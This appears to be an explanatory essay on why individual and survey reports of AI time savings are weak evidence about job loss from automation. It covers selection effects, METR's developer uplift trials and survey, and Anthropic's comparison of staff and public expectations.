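# Whose experiences of AI assistance count as evidence about job loss from automation

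## What one person's experience can show about jobs in general

Forecasts of how many jobs artificial intelligence will eliminate rest partly on reports from people who already work with it. Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because AI does work that employers used to pay people to do. Automation risk is the chance that displacement reaches a given job, occupation or share of the workforce within a stated time. People who report on AI at work usually describe uplift, the change in their speed or output from using AI, rather than displacement or automation risk. Most of them estimate their own uplift, so their reports are self-reports rather than measurements.

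A programmer's statement that AI has tripled her speed may well be accurate, but estimating job losses from it requires several quantities that she has no way of knowing. A reader who reasons that one programmer can now do the work of three, so two in three programming jobs will go and other office work will follow, has to assume those quantities.

### From hours saved to jobs lost

A formula sets out the missing steps:

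D = Σ (L × a × s × p)

D is the number of jobs displaced, and the sum runs over occupations. L is the number of jobs in an occupation, a is the share of its working hours in which people use AI, s is the share of those hours that AI saves, and p is the share of the saved hours that employers turn into fewer jobs. Economists call the share of individual time savings that becomes either more output or fewer jobs "pass-through", so p is one part of pass-through.

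*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model similar to the first three terms. It multiplies each task's share of the economy by the share of workers who use AI for it and by the gain those workers get. The sum across tasks gives a change in productivity. It doesn't measure employment, so p has to be a separate step.

Suppose AI helps the programmer with tasks that used to fill half her week, so a is 0.5. She does those tasks three times as fast, so a three-hour task takes one hour and s is two-thirds. Multiplying a by s gives one-third, or about 13 hours saved in a 40-hour week. A third of all jobs would disappear only if everyone in the economy had the same a and s as she does, and every employer cut staff in proportion to the hours saved.

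Her report is evidence about s for the tasks she does and about a for her own week. It isn't evidence about p, which depends on what her employer does with the spare hours and on whether customers buy more software once it costs less to make. A firm that expands and hires has a p below zero, and one that cuts staff before the savings arrive has a p above one. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), 85% of chatbot users in Denmark said they moved the time they saved into other job tasks.

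She also can't report on other people's a and s, and even the people most like her are less of a guide than one would expect. Bick and colleagues asked workers which of their job's main tasks they perform and which of those they use AI for. The task accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to 13%, and adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. So two programmers with the same duties can differ a great deal in how they use AI. Although 81% of computer programmers use AI somewhere in their job, no task in any line of work is done with AI by more than 70% of the people who perform it.

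Bick and colleagues explain this with a simple rule that a worker adopts AI for a task when the gain outweighs the obstacles. Some obstacles depend on the task (confidential data, for example) and others on the worker (skill, beliefs, past experience). If the rule is roughly right, people adopt AI first where the gain is large, so applying the gain on those tasks to the rest of the economy's work gives too high a figure.

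### The national baseline

The most useful figures for the whole US workforce come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter and publish the results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The survey covers generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Workers who used it for their job in the previous week report how many days they used it and for how long. They answer in ranges, so the researchers take the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible number of hours. The researchers also ask how many extra hours the same work would have taken without AI. People who did not use it count as zero.

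Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of work hours that Americans spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the time they reported saving rose from 1.4% to 2.2% of all work hours over the same period. Dividing the hours saved by the hours of use gives about 20 minutes saved per hour, so an hour of work with AI replaces about an hour and twenty minutes without it, compared with three hours for the programmer.

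Both figures fell in the newest wave, from August 2026, to 5.3% of hours spent using AI and 2.1% saved. The share of workers who use AI for their job also fell, from 45% in May to 40.5%. One dip in a survey of this size is weak evidence of a reversal. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that the share of hours with AI among computing and mathematical workers fell from 11.9% to 9.7% during 2025, then rose to 15.1% by spring 2026.

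If p is one, the share of jobs lost equals the share of hours saved. The 2024 figure then gives 14 lost jobs per thousand, and the mid-2026 figure gives 22 per thousand, or a little over three million in a workforce of 150 million. The survey measures savings against the hours people work now, not the hours they would have worked without AI, but the difference is negligible when savings are this small. Three million is a lot of people, but it is about a fifteenth of what the reader gets by treating everyone as the programmer. The share of hours saved has been rising by roughly half a percentage point a year.

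The true figure could be higher than 22 per thousand. Respondents can only report AI that they know they are using, and the top bracket for time saved is "more than 4" hours, so people who save five hours are grouped with people who save twenty. The survey also misses work that employers hand entirely to AI. But the figure could also be too high, since people may overestimate the time they save.

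Employment data have not ruled out a p of one, which would mean that all reported time savings turn into lower employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared occupations with high and low exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already helping with. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1% faster in the more exposed group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a relative fall of about 5% to a rise of nearly 8%. Put on the same scale as the time savings, the interval includes employment losses of up to 0.39 per unit of AI time, and a p of one would mean a loss of about 0.36. A finding of "no clear effect" on jobs is therefore compatible with a p of one, because people still spend so few hours with AI. The margin is thin, and it depends on assuming that hours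 with AI rise in proportion to exposure. Meng and Chen also chose several of their settings after seeing the results.

### Who the heavy users are

Counting users makes AI use look much larger than counting hours does. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Time savings are even more uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,275 American workers from the summer of 2026. It found that 55% do not use AI regularly, and that the 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

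The people who save time are also not a cross-section of the workforce. These are the shares of workers in Lazer and colleagues' survey who say AI saves them at least an hour a week:

| | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Graduate degree: 59% | High school: 20% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 54% | Under $50,000: 19% |
| Industry | Information and technology: 74% | Hospitality or service: 20% |
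| Sex | Men: 38% | Women: 27% |
| Age | 25 to 44: 39% | 18 to 24: 25% |

The spread is wider by occupation. Bick and colleagues estimate that 87% of computer and information research scientists and 80% of chief executives use AI at work, compared with 11% of maids and housekeeping cleaners and 8% of receptionists.

In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), about half of AI users saved almost no time, a small group saved more than 20% of their hours, and a few took longer than before. People whose work week has not changed have little reason to post about it, so the accounts that circulate probably come disproportionately from people who saved a lot of time.

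Heavy users' experience may still show what other workers will experience later. Among people who use AI at work, those who were already using it six months earlier apply it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users, against an average of 4.7 tasks performed. Bick and colleagues read this as a sign that people learn on one task and carry the skill to others, but they acknowledge that the longer-standing users may have been keener from the start.

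Workers who rarely use AI can still be replaced by automation. For example, a receptionist who has never opened a chatbot can lose her job to an automated phone line that her employer buys.

### Experts, enthusiasts and people with secure jobs

Three kinds of people supply a large part of the testimony about AI and work, and each can mislead in both directions.

Elite experts, the people at the top of a field, differ from most of their colleagues in their tasks, skills and access to AI. A leading researcher may have the newest models, the money to run them at length, and the judgement to spot wrong answers quickly. She can save far more time with AI than an ordinary member of her profession, so a forecast based on her savings would overstate job loss. But she also works on the hardest problems in the field, so she may be right that AI cannot do her job even if it is taking over the routine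 work of her junior colleagues.

Early adopters use AI much sooner and more heavily than most of the workforce. The adoption rule above implies that they start with the tasks where AI helps most, so their savings overstate what AI would save on the remaining tasks. Their reports can also leave out other people's hours. A consultant who used to pay a freelance designer for slides, and now makes them herself with AI, might report saving an hour or two. Her report would leave out the designer, who lost the whole commission and was never asked about it.

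Tenure, seniority, licensing or ownership protects insulated professionals, whatever AI can do. They may assume that their staff gain as much from AI as they do. Gallup found that 21% of leaders who use AI say it has had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees without managerial duties. A director who assumes that the whole department saves as much time as she does will overestimate how many staff are spare. Insulated professionals may also underestimate the threat to other people's jobs because their own feel secure. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 9% of the people who set strategy for their organisation expect AI to have only a negative impact on their own job over the next five years, compared with 22% of workers with limited experience who usually follow instructions. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, so the strategists' answers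 are poor evidence about junior workers' jobs.

### Who gets to answer

These are all selection effects, distortions that arise when the people, tasks or firms someone observes differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. For example, a survey taken at a swimming pool would overestimate the share of adults who can swim, even if everyone answered truthfully, and surveying a thousand more people at the same pool would not correct the error.

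Non-response can bias a survey even when its invitation list is sound. If a school sends home a questionnaire asking whether parents have time for evening meetings, the parents with the least time do not fill it in. Surveys about AI have the same weakness. Bick and colleagues recruit from a commercial online panel that pays members a small amount for each questionnaire, and people who join such panels may be more at ease with software than average. The researchers try to make their sample representative of the population, partly by reweighting, which means counting over-represented groups for less and under-represented groups for more. This corrects for differences in age, education or occupation, but not for differences that nobody recorded, such as a liking for new gadgets. It is somewhat reassuring that their estimate of how many people use ChatGPT closely matches one from a survey that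 drew home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

Survivorship bias is harder to correct, because only the people who remain can answer. The series on hours saved at work covers only people who have jobs. When a translator loses her job to AI and finds no other, she drops out of the series, and it does not count the work AI now does in her place as either hours worked with AI or hours saved.

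## METR's developer trials and survey: who takes part

Workers who estimate how much time AI saves them have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. An uplift trial measures the difference by randomly assigning people or tasks to work with or without AI, or with different AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run several such trials with skilled programmers. It mainly wants to know how much AI speeds up AI research, the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so it did not try to recruit a cross-section of the workforce. METR has also explained why it distrusts one of its own trials, and most of its reasons concern who took part.

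### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to write. They recruited through METR's professional networks and by approaching active contributors to large projects, and paid the developers $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

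Each developer listed work their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Developers recorded their screens and noted how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Because the task list was fixed before the coin flip, AI could not make anyone look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

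The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. After adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The AI tools date from the first half of 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the 19% figure is out of date.

The developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before starting, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the later estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers' estimate implies 48 minutes with it, while the measured effect implies about 71.

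These developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. This is an easy mistake because developers do each task only once, so after finishing one with AI they can only imagine how it would have gone without it. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker.

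Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists came mostly from leading university departments, and the machine-learning specialists from AI companies and leading universities. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time developers took by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. Both predictions were further from the measured result than those of the developers who did the work.

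In the formula D = Σ (L × a × s × p), s is the share of hours that AI saves. The developers' own estimate puts s at 0.20, while the trial's measurement puts it at −0.19. The national survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming also relies on people's own estimates, and its respondents reported savings of about 25%, close to what the developers believed. If the respondents were wrong by as much as the developers, the national saving would be a loss.

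But there are good reasons not to assume the same error elsewhere. Becker and colleagues note that studies outside software have found substantial gains from AI, and that their own setting was a hard one for it. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and kept using it when it did not help. They knew their projects well and needed little assistance, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked experienced contributors' unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line of code has to stay. A newcomer to a small project has few of these disadvantages, and Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with a large speed-up for such a person.

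One of the 16 developers made a similar point in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer found it plausible that early-2025 AI models had slowed people down on a selected kind of task, and objected only to broader readings of the result. The developer also accepted that the result was a reason to put less trust in feeling faster with AI now.

Developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join a study that took it away for half of their tasks. Becker and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out this possible explanation for their results. Within a year, such reluctance had become METR's main problem.

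### The people and tasks missing from the late-2025 trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, again using a coin flip for each task. In February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable. The main reason, according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, was that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

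Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited another 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. In the results below, from METR (2026), a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
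| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% may partly reflect progress in AI. Between the trials, many developers had taken up agents, programs such as Claude Code and Codex that carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for how much. Both of the later intervals include zero. The two figures also describe different groups, since the +19% comes from all 16 developers and the −18% from the ten who agreed to return for a third of the pay. The estimate for the new recruits is closer to zero than the one for the returning developers, even though METR recruited some of them from small, new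 projects, where the 2025 paper suggested AI would help more. That may be chance, because the intervals overlap widely, or it may reflect which developers were still willing to join.

The coin flip can't correct for this. It makes the tasks with AI comparable to the tasks without AI, but it only applies to people who sign up and to tasks they submit.

METR reports that a growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid for work they chose themselves. One participant said that too much work without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers who stay away are those who expect the most from AI, so without them the measured time saving is probably too small.

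Developers who joined could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand, for fear that the coin flip would forbid AI. Withholding such tasks also makes the measured time saving too small.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 1.8 hours each and the other four take half an hour each, so AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 12.8, a saving of 36%. If she withholds those four tasks from the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 10.8 with AI. The trial then finds a saving of 10%, even though its measurements are correct and the random assignment worked as intended.

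Most developers in METR's trial did not go that far. If four out of ten developers withhold tasks as she does and the other six submit everything, the pooled saving comes out at 29%, compared with a true 36%. If two more developers, for whom AI cuts all work by three-quarters, refuse to join, the true saving across all twelve is 42.5%, but the trial's estimate is still 29%. The error grows as more people come to depend on AI, which is when accurate estimates matter more.

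METR also cut its pay between the trials, from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who would accept a tedious three-hour task for $450 might refuse it for $150, so the cut probably made both kinds of absence more common and lowered the measured saving further. METR believes the developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more than the money. The data can't separate the two effects, because pay fell in the same months that the tools improved.

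Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. They probably abandoned the work that was slowest by hand, which would again make AI look less helpful than it is. For example, if one task takes two hours without AI and another takes ten, abandoning the longer one lowers the average time without AI from six hours to two, so AI appears to save less time.

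Agents make it harder to measure how long tasks take, and the error can go in either direction. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If the two tasks overlap for two hours and she records two hours for each, AI looks half as fast as it was. If she records the time she spent typing instructions but forgets the time she spent checking the result, AI looks faster than it was.

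METR lists two other complications that could raise or lower the estimate. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, favoring work that suits AI, so a difference in time may not correspond to a difference in value. Others said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. An agent may take longer because it writes extra tests that improve the software, or finish sooner with careless code that somebody has to fix later.

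METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. That conclusion depends on AI helping most with the tasks that developers withheld. They withheld those tasks because they expected AI to help with them, but in early 2025 developers expected AI to speed up their work and it slowed them down.

An outside analysis gives the assumption some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's released data, which show a 6% speed-up across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, although the difference is modest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast, so the 12% probably makes the forecasts look better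 than they were.

TFD also estimated how the missing work might change the average. If half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and they resemble the most favourable part of the sample, including the developer with the largest estimated speed-up (25%), the average rises to about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise and says that it can't truly correct for observations nobody made. The missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. If AI had saved 90% of the time on the missing half, as when a task takes two hours instead of twenty, the average would be 48%.

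How much this uncertainty matters depends on what is being forecast. METR notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error in an average for experienced open-source developers in late 2025. But the trial provides almost no evidence about how much time AI saves people who have organised all their work around it, because those people stayed away. It also provides little evidence about junior programmers. Its participants had a median of ten years' experience, and Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which less experienced workers gained more from AI.

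### A survey that one in fifty people answered

METR's survey of early 2026 has the opposite weakness, because nobody had to give up AI to take part and people with a strong interest in the subject had more reason to answer. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026) reports answers from 349 technical workers, collected between February and April 2026. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and people who had founded or managed a business or team (48). METR found them on the code-sharing site GitHub, in university and conference directories, among its staff's contacts and on the social network X. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each.

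Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and a rate that low could distort the results a great deal. Suppose METR writes to 1,000 people, of whom 100 have doubled the value of their work with AI and 900 have gained nothing. If 11% of the doublers reply and 1% of the others do, METR receives 20 answers, 11 of them from doublers. The median answer is then 2x, even though the median person contacted gained nothing. The bias could also run the other way, since the people who gain most may be too busy to fill in a long questionnaire. But half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and respondents who used AI more or had longer experience with it reported larger gains, so the sample probably overrepresents people who report large gains.

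METR asked about gains in speed, meaning how much longer the tasks would have taken without AI, and in value, meaning how much more the work is worth to the person, the team or its leadership. The median speed gain was 3x, equivalent to doing an hour's work in 20 minutes. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

The two answers differ mainly because people take on new tasks once AI has made them quick. METR gives the example of an academic who builds a website. Suppose she spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work at her usual pace, and the other four on a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a 3.9x speedup. But she would never have spent three weeks on that website, and if it adds little to her research, the value of her work has hardly changed.

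The 3.9x is the wrong number for calculating hours saved in a forecast of job loss. Most of the hours it includes were never part of anyone's job, so saving them doesn't let an employer cut a post. The exception is work she would otherwise have paid someone else to do, like the slides the consultant used to commission.

One of METR's value questions is close to a direct question about jobs. METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The question takes the present amount of work as given, but without AI the employer might have produced less and hired nobody. A forecaster who reads an answer of two as a sign that one worker with AI now does two people's jobs could therefore be wrong.

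METR compared answers to the three value questions and found moderate correlations. Two of the questions should have given almost the same result, but the answers differed noticeably. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that she would have produced half the value in one month without it. METR also marked contradictory or impossible responses, such as shares of work hours that added up to far more than 100%, and removed 10 of the 359 respondents. These checks can detect inconsistent answers but can't show whether consistent answers are accurate.

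As another check, METR asked respondents how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep using AI for that month. The median answer was 29%. That is roughly consistent with a large gain from AI, but METR treats it as weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer.

METR checked the largest claims most directly, by looking in detail at the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match what it knows of AI agents. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR therefore could not confirm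 a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. These cases are weak evidence about the people who answered 1.5x or 2x, but they do show that the highest answers deserve the most doubt.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. METR suggests that they may have lowered their answers, either towards the truth or too far, because they know about the 40-point error in the early-2025 trial. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favours the view that its staff corrected an exaggeration that remained in other respondents' answers.

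Differences in reply rates may also partly explain the staff's lower figure. METR's staff and their contacts answered at a much higher rate than the strangers whom METR emailed. People with unremarkable experiences tend to ignore an email from an organisation they do not know, so the strangers' figures would include fewer of them. If more people in the other groups had replied, their figures might have been closer to the staff's. The survey can't separate this effect from a difference in knowledge, because the people who knew most about the earlier error were also the most likely to answer.

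There is also reason to doubt the survey's figures for the past. Respondents put their value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. They were mostly different people doing different work from the developers in METR's early-2025 trial, and some may really have gained 30%. But METR points out that 1.3x is close to what the trial's developers perceived. The trial's timings, taken over the same months, showed a slowdown.

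The time changes of −18% and −4% in the late-2025 trial are equivalent to working at about 1.2 and 1.04 times normal speed, compared with 3 times in the survey a few months later. The results differ partly because the tools improved in between, the trial missed many of the heaviest users while the survey drew them in, and respondents counted tasks they would never have done by hand. Respondents also had to estimate their gains, and the early-2025 trial showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, so neither result can replace the other.

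METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains from AI, because they decide what to spend on it and may judge more soberly. A manager sees more people's work than any single employee does, but a manager who is also an insulated professional may be further from the daily work and no better at imagining it without AI.

### One fixed task and two models

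When METR gave up on its late-2025 design, it listed several replacements. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people would accept the conditions. It could randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less opportunity to withhold tasks, but those who dislike giving up AI for half of their work would dislike giving it up completely even more. It could also give everyone the same task, and in November 2026 it published a small trial of this kind.

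METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes the pilot. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training for a particular purpose. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot's purpose was to test the method, and METR's notes go through less review than its main research.

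The design removes most of the problems that spoiled the late-2025 trial. All participants have AI, so heavy users don't have to give it up to take part. METR chooses the task, so participants can't withhold or replace tasks that suit AI. Bravansky and Mahamud compare how long the two groups take to reach the same level of performance, so neither group can look faster by accepting a worse result. Counting only active working time should also reduce confusion about the hours when an agent works alone.

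The drawback is that the pilot has no group without AI. The 1.8x is a comparison between two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working by hand. If people with Opus 4.6 worked twice as fast on this task as people without AI, and the gains multiply, people with Fable 5 would be 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. If Opus 4.6 saved no time, they would be 1.8 times as fast. A forecaster can therefore use the result as evidence of how quickly s is rising for this kind of work, but not of how large s is.

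The choice of a single task brings back a problem that METR's early-2025 trial was meant to avoid. Becker and colleagues criticised experiments with artificial tasks, including one in which developers with AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server, a task that is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the models' training data. For that reason they let developers bring their own work, which later allowed people to withhold tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) raises the same objection to studies that compare models on assigned tasks, which can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Making a script run faster also suits AI better than much of a developer's week does, because anyone can check the result by timing it, and no such test exists for deciding which feature to build or persuading a colleague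 to approve it.

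## Anthropic's staff and the American public answer the same questions

A speed-up from one AI model to a stronger one affects jobs only if ordinary workers eventually get the stronger model and use it well. Employees of Anthropic, which makes both of the models in METR's pilot, get new tools early and use them heavily. In August 2026 the company asked its staff and a large sample of American adults mostly the same questions about what they expect AI to do by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published in October, compares their answers.

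### Two samples and one questionnaire

Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, describes its design. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults who had signed up to an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and household income. Half of these adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments, asked all of them about 2030, and did not weight their answers.

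| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task that suits AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% (people with jobs) | Over half |
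| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today. Their answers diverge about the future, though the public still expects a lot. The public's answer of 28% of working hours is about five times the 5.3% that Americans spent using generative AI in August 2026, although the survey asked what AI could do, while the 5.3% measures actual use.

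Part of the gap on questions about people's own work would exist even if everyone agreed about AI, because Anthropic's staff have different jobs from most Americans. Suppose everyone believed that AI would do 90% of desk work and 10% of manual work by 2030. A company of only desk workers would then report 90%, while a workforce split evenly between desk and manual work would average 50%. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't depend on the respondent's job, and the gap there is still 52 points.

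The 26% figure covers only people who use AI at work. In the Harvard tracker, about 40% of workers did so that month, so savings this large would apply to roughly one American worker in ten. The savings are also self-reported, like the estimates that were off by 40 points in METR's first trial.

Sacher and colleagues did not ask people to forecast economic growth, but used an economic model that Anthropic had built to calculate the growth each person's answers imply. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between the public's 5.4% and the staff's 17.1%. The public's figure uses only the 3,259 people who answered every question the calculation needed, about 60% of the half of the sample asked about 2030. On any given question, between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", an option the staff did not have. If the people who are unsure about AI also expect less from it,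 5.4% is too high for the whole public, and the true gap is wider.

Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September. The implied growth rate was 5.6%, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. The public's answers are therefore fairly stable, but a second sample from the same kind of panel would have any bias that the first had.

### A shared view of unemployment

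In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the strength of the link is very similar. For example, if warehouse clerks and Anthropic engineers are typical of their groups, clerks who expect AI to be able to do 80% of their work will forecast higher unemployment than clerks who expect 30%, and the gap will be about the same among engineers. Sacher and colleagues infer that the two groups share a theory of the labour market but differ in their experience of AI, and so in what they expect it to be able to do.

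*Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an automatically written news brief from DoNews, reports that staff forecast unemployment of more than 12% in 2030, while the public forecasts 8%. The share of their own work that staff expect AI to be able to do is 47 percentage points higher than the public's figure, but their unemployment forecast is only about four points higher. Neither group assumes that a job disappears as soon as AI can do most of it.

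Agreement between the two groups doesn't make their shared view correct. Anthropic's engineers know more than most people about what AI can do, but not about how a hospital or a chain of bakeries will respond to it. Their answers therefore add little evidence about p, the share of saved hours that employers turn into fewer jobs.

The link may not reflect reasoning about jobs at all, since people who expect rapid progress in general will tend to give high answers to both questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern among the company's customers, where the users with the largest speed-ups were also more concerned about displacement.

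### The argument that heavy users see the future first

If the groups differ mainly in what they have seen AI do, the public may come to agree with the staff once it has seen the same things. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer made the best-known version of this argument in February 2026 in *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay that drew 65 million views on X within two days. He compares the moment with February 2020, when few people had taken in the news about a virus overseas. He says he describes in plain English what he wants built, leaves for several hours, and returns to find the work done better than he could have done it. He thinks most people underestimate AI because they judge it by models they tried in 2023 or 2024. He also cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete alone doubles every four to seven months.

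The argument requires only that other workers later get what heavy users have now, even if heavy users aren't typical today. Companies release their models, prices fall, and people learn to use AI on one task and carry the skill to others, as Bick and colleagues' data suggest. On this view, an accountant's a and s will match an Anthropic engineer's current ones in a year or two, and a survey of current workers will always be out of date. Anthropic's economists take a cautious form of this position. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, write that the company "could be a leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. Peter McCrory, who worked on both reports, puts the company about a year and a half ahead, according to DoNews.

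Older data allow a rough test of that lag. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. If the rest of the economy were a year and a half behind, American workers would have been near 28% in early 2026. Even computing and mathematical workers, the group most like Anthropic's engineers, spent only 15.1% of their hours with AI that spring. The comparison is loose, because staff were recalling the earlier figure and the share of work in which someone uses Claude differs from the share of hours spent using AI. But it suggests that the lag is longer than a year and a half for most workers, and it may be growing because Anthropic's own use is still rising.

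### What happened to hiring at Anthropic

Wilmers and colleagues examined Anthropic's employment records, software logs, calendars and hiring assessments. They found that by August 2026, the AI agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one.

These ratios measure activity rather than output. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, explains that the count adds up the hours of all subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. If ten subagents each work for an hour on one employee request, that counts as ten hours. Agents also spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person to reply. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters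 to the business.

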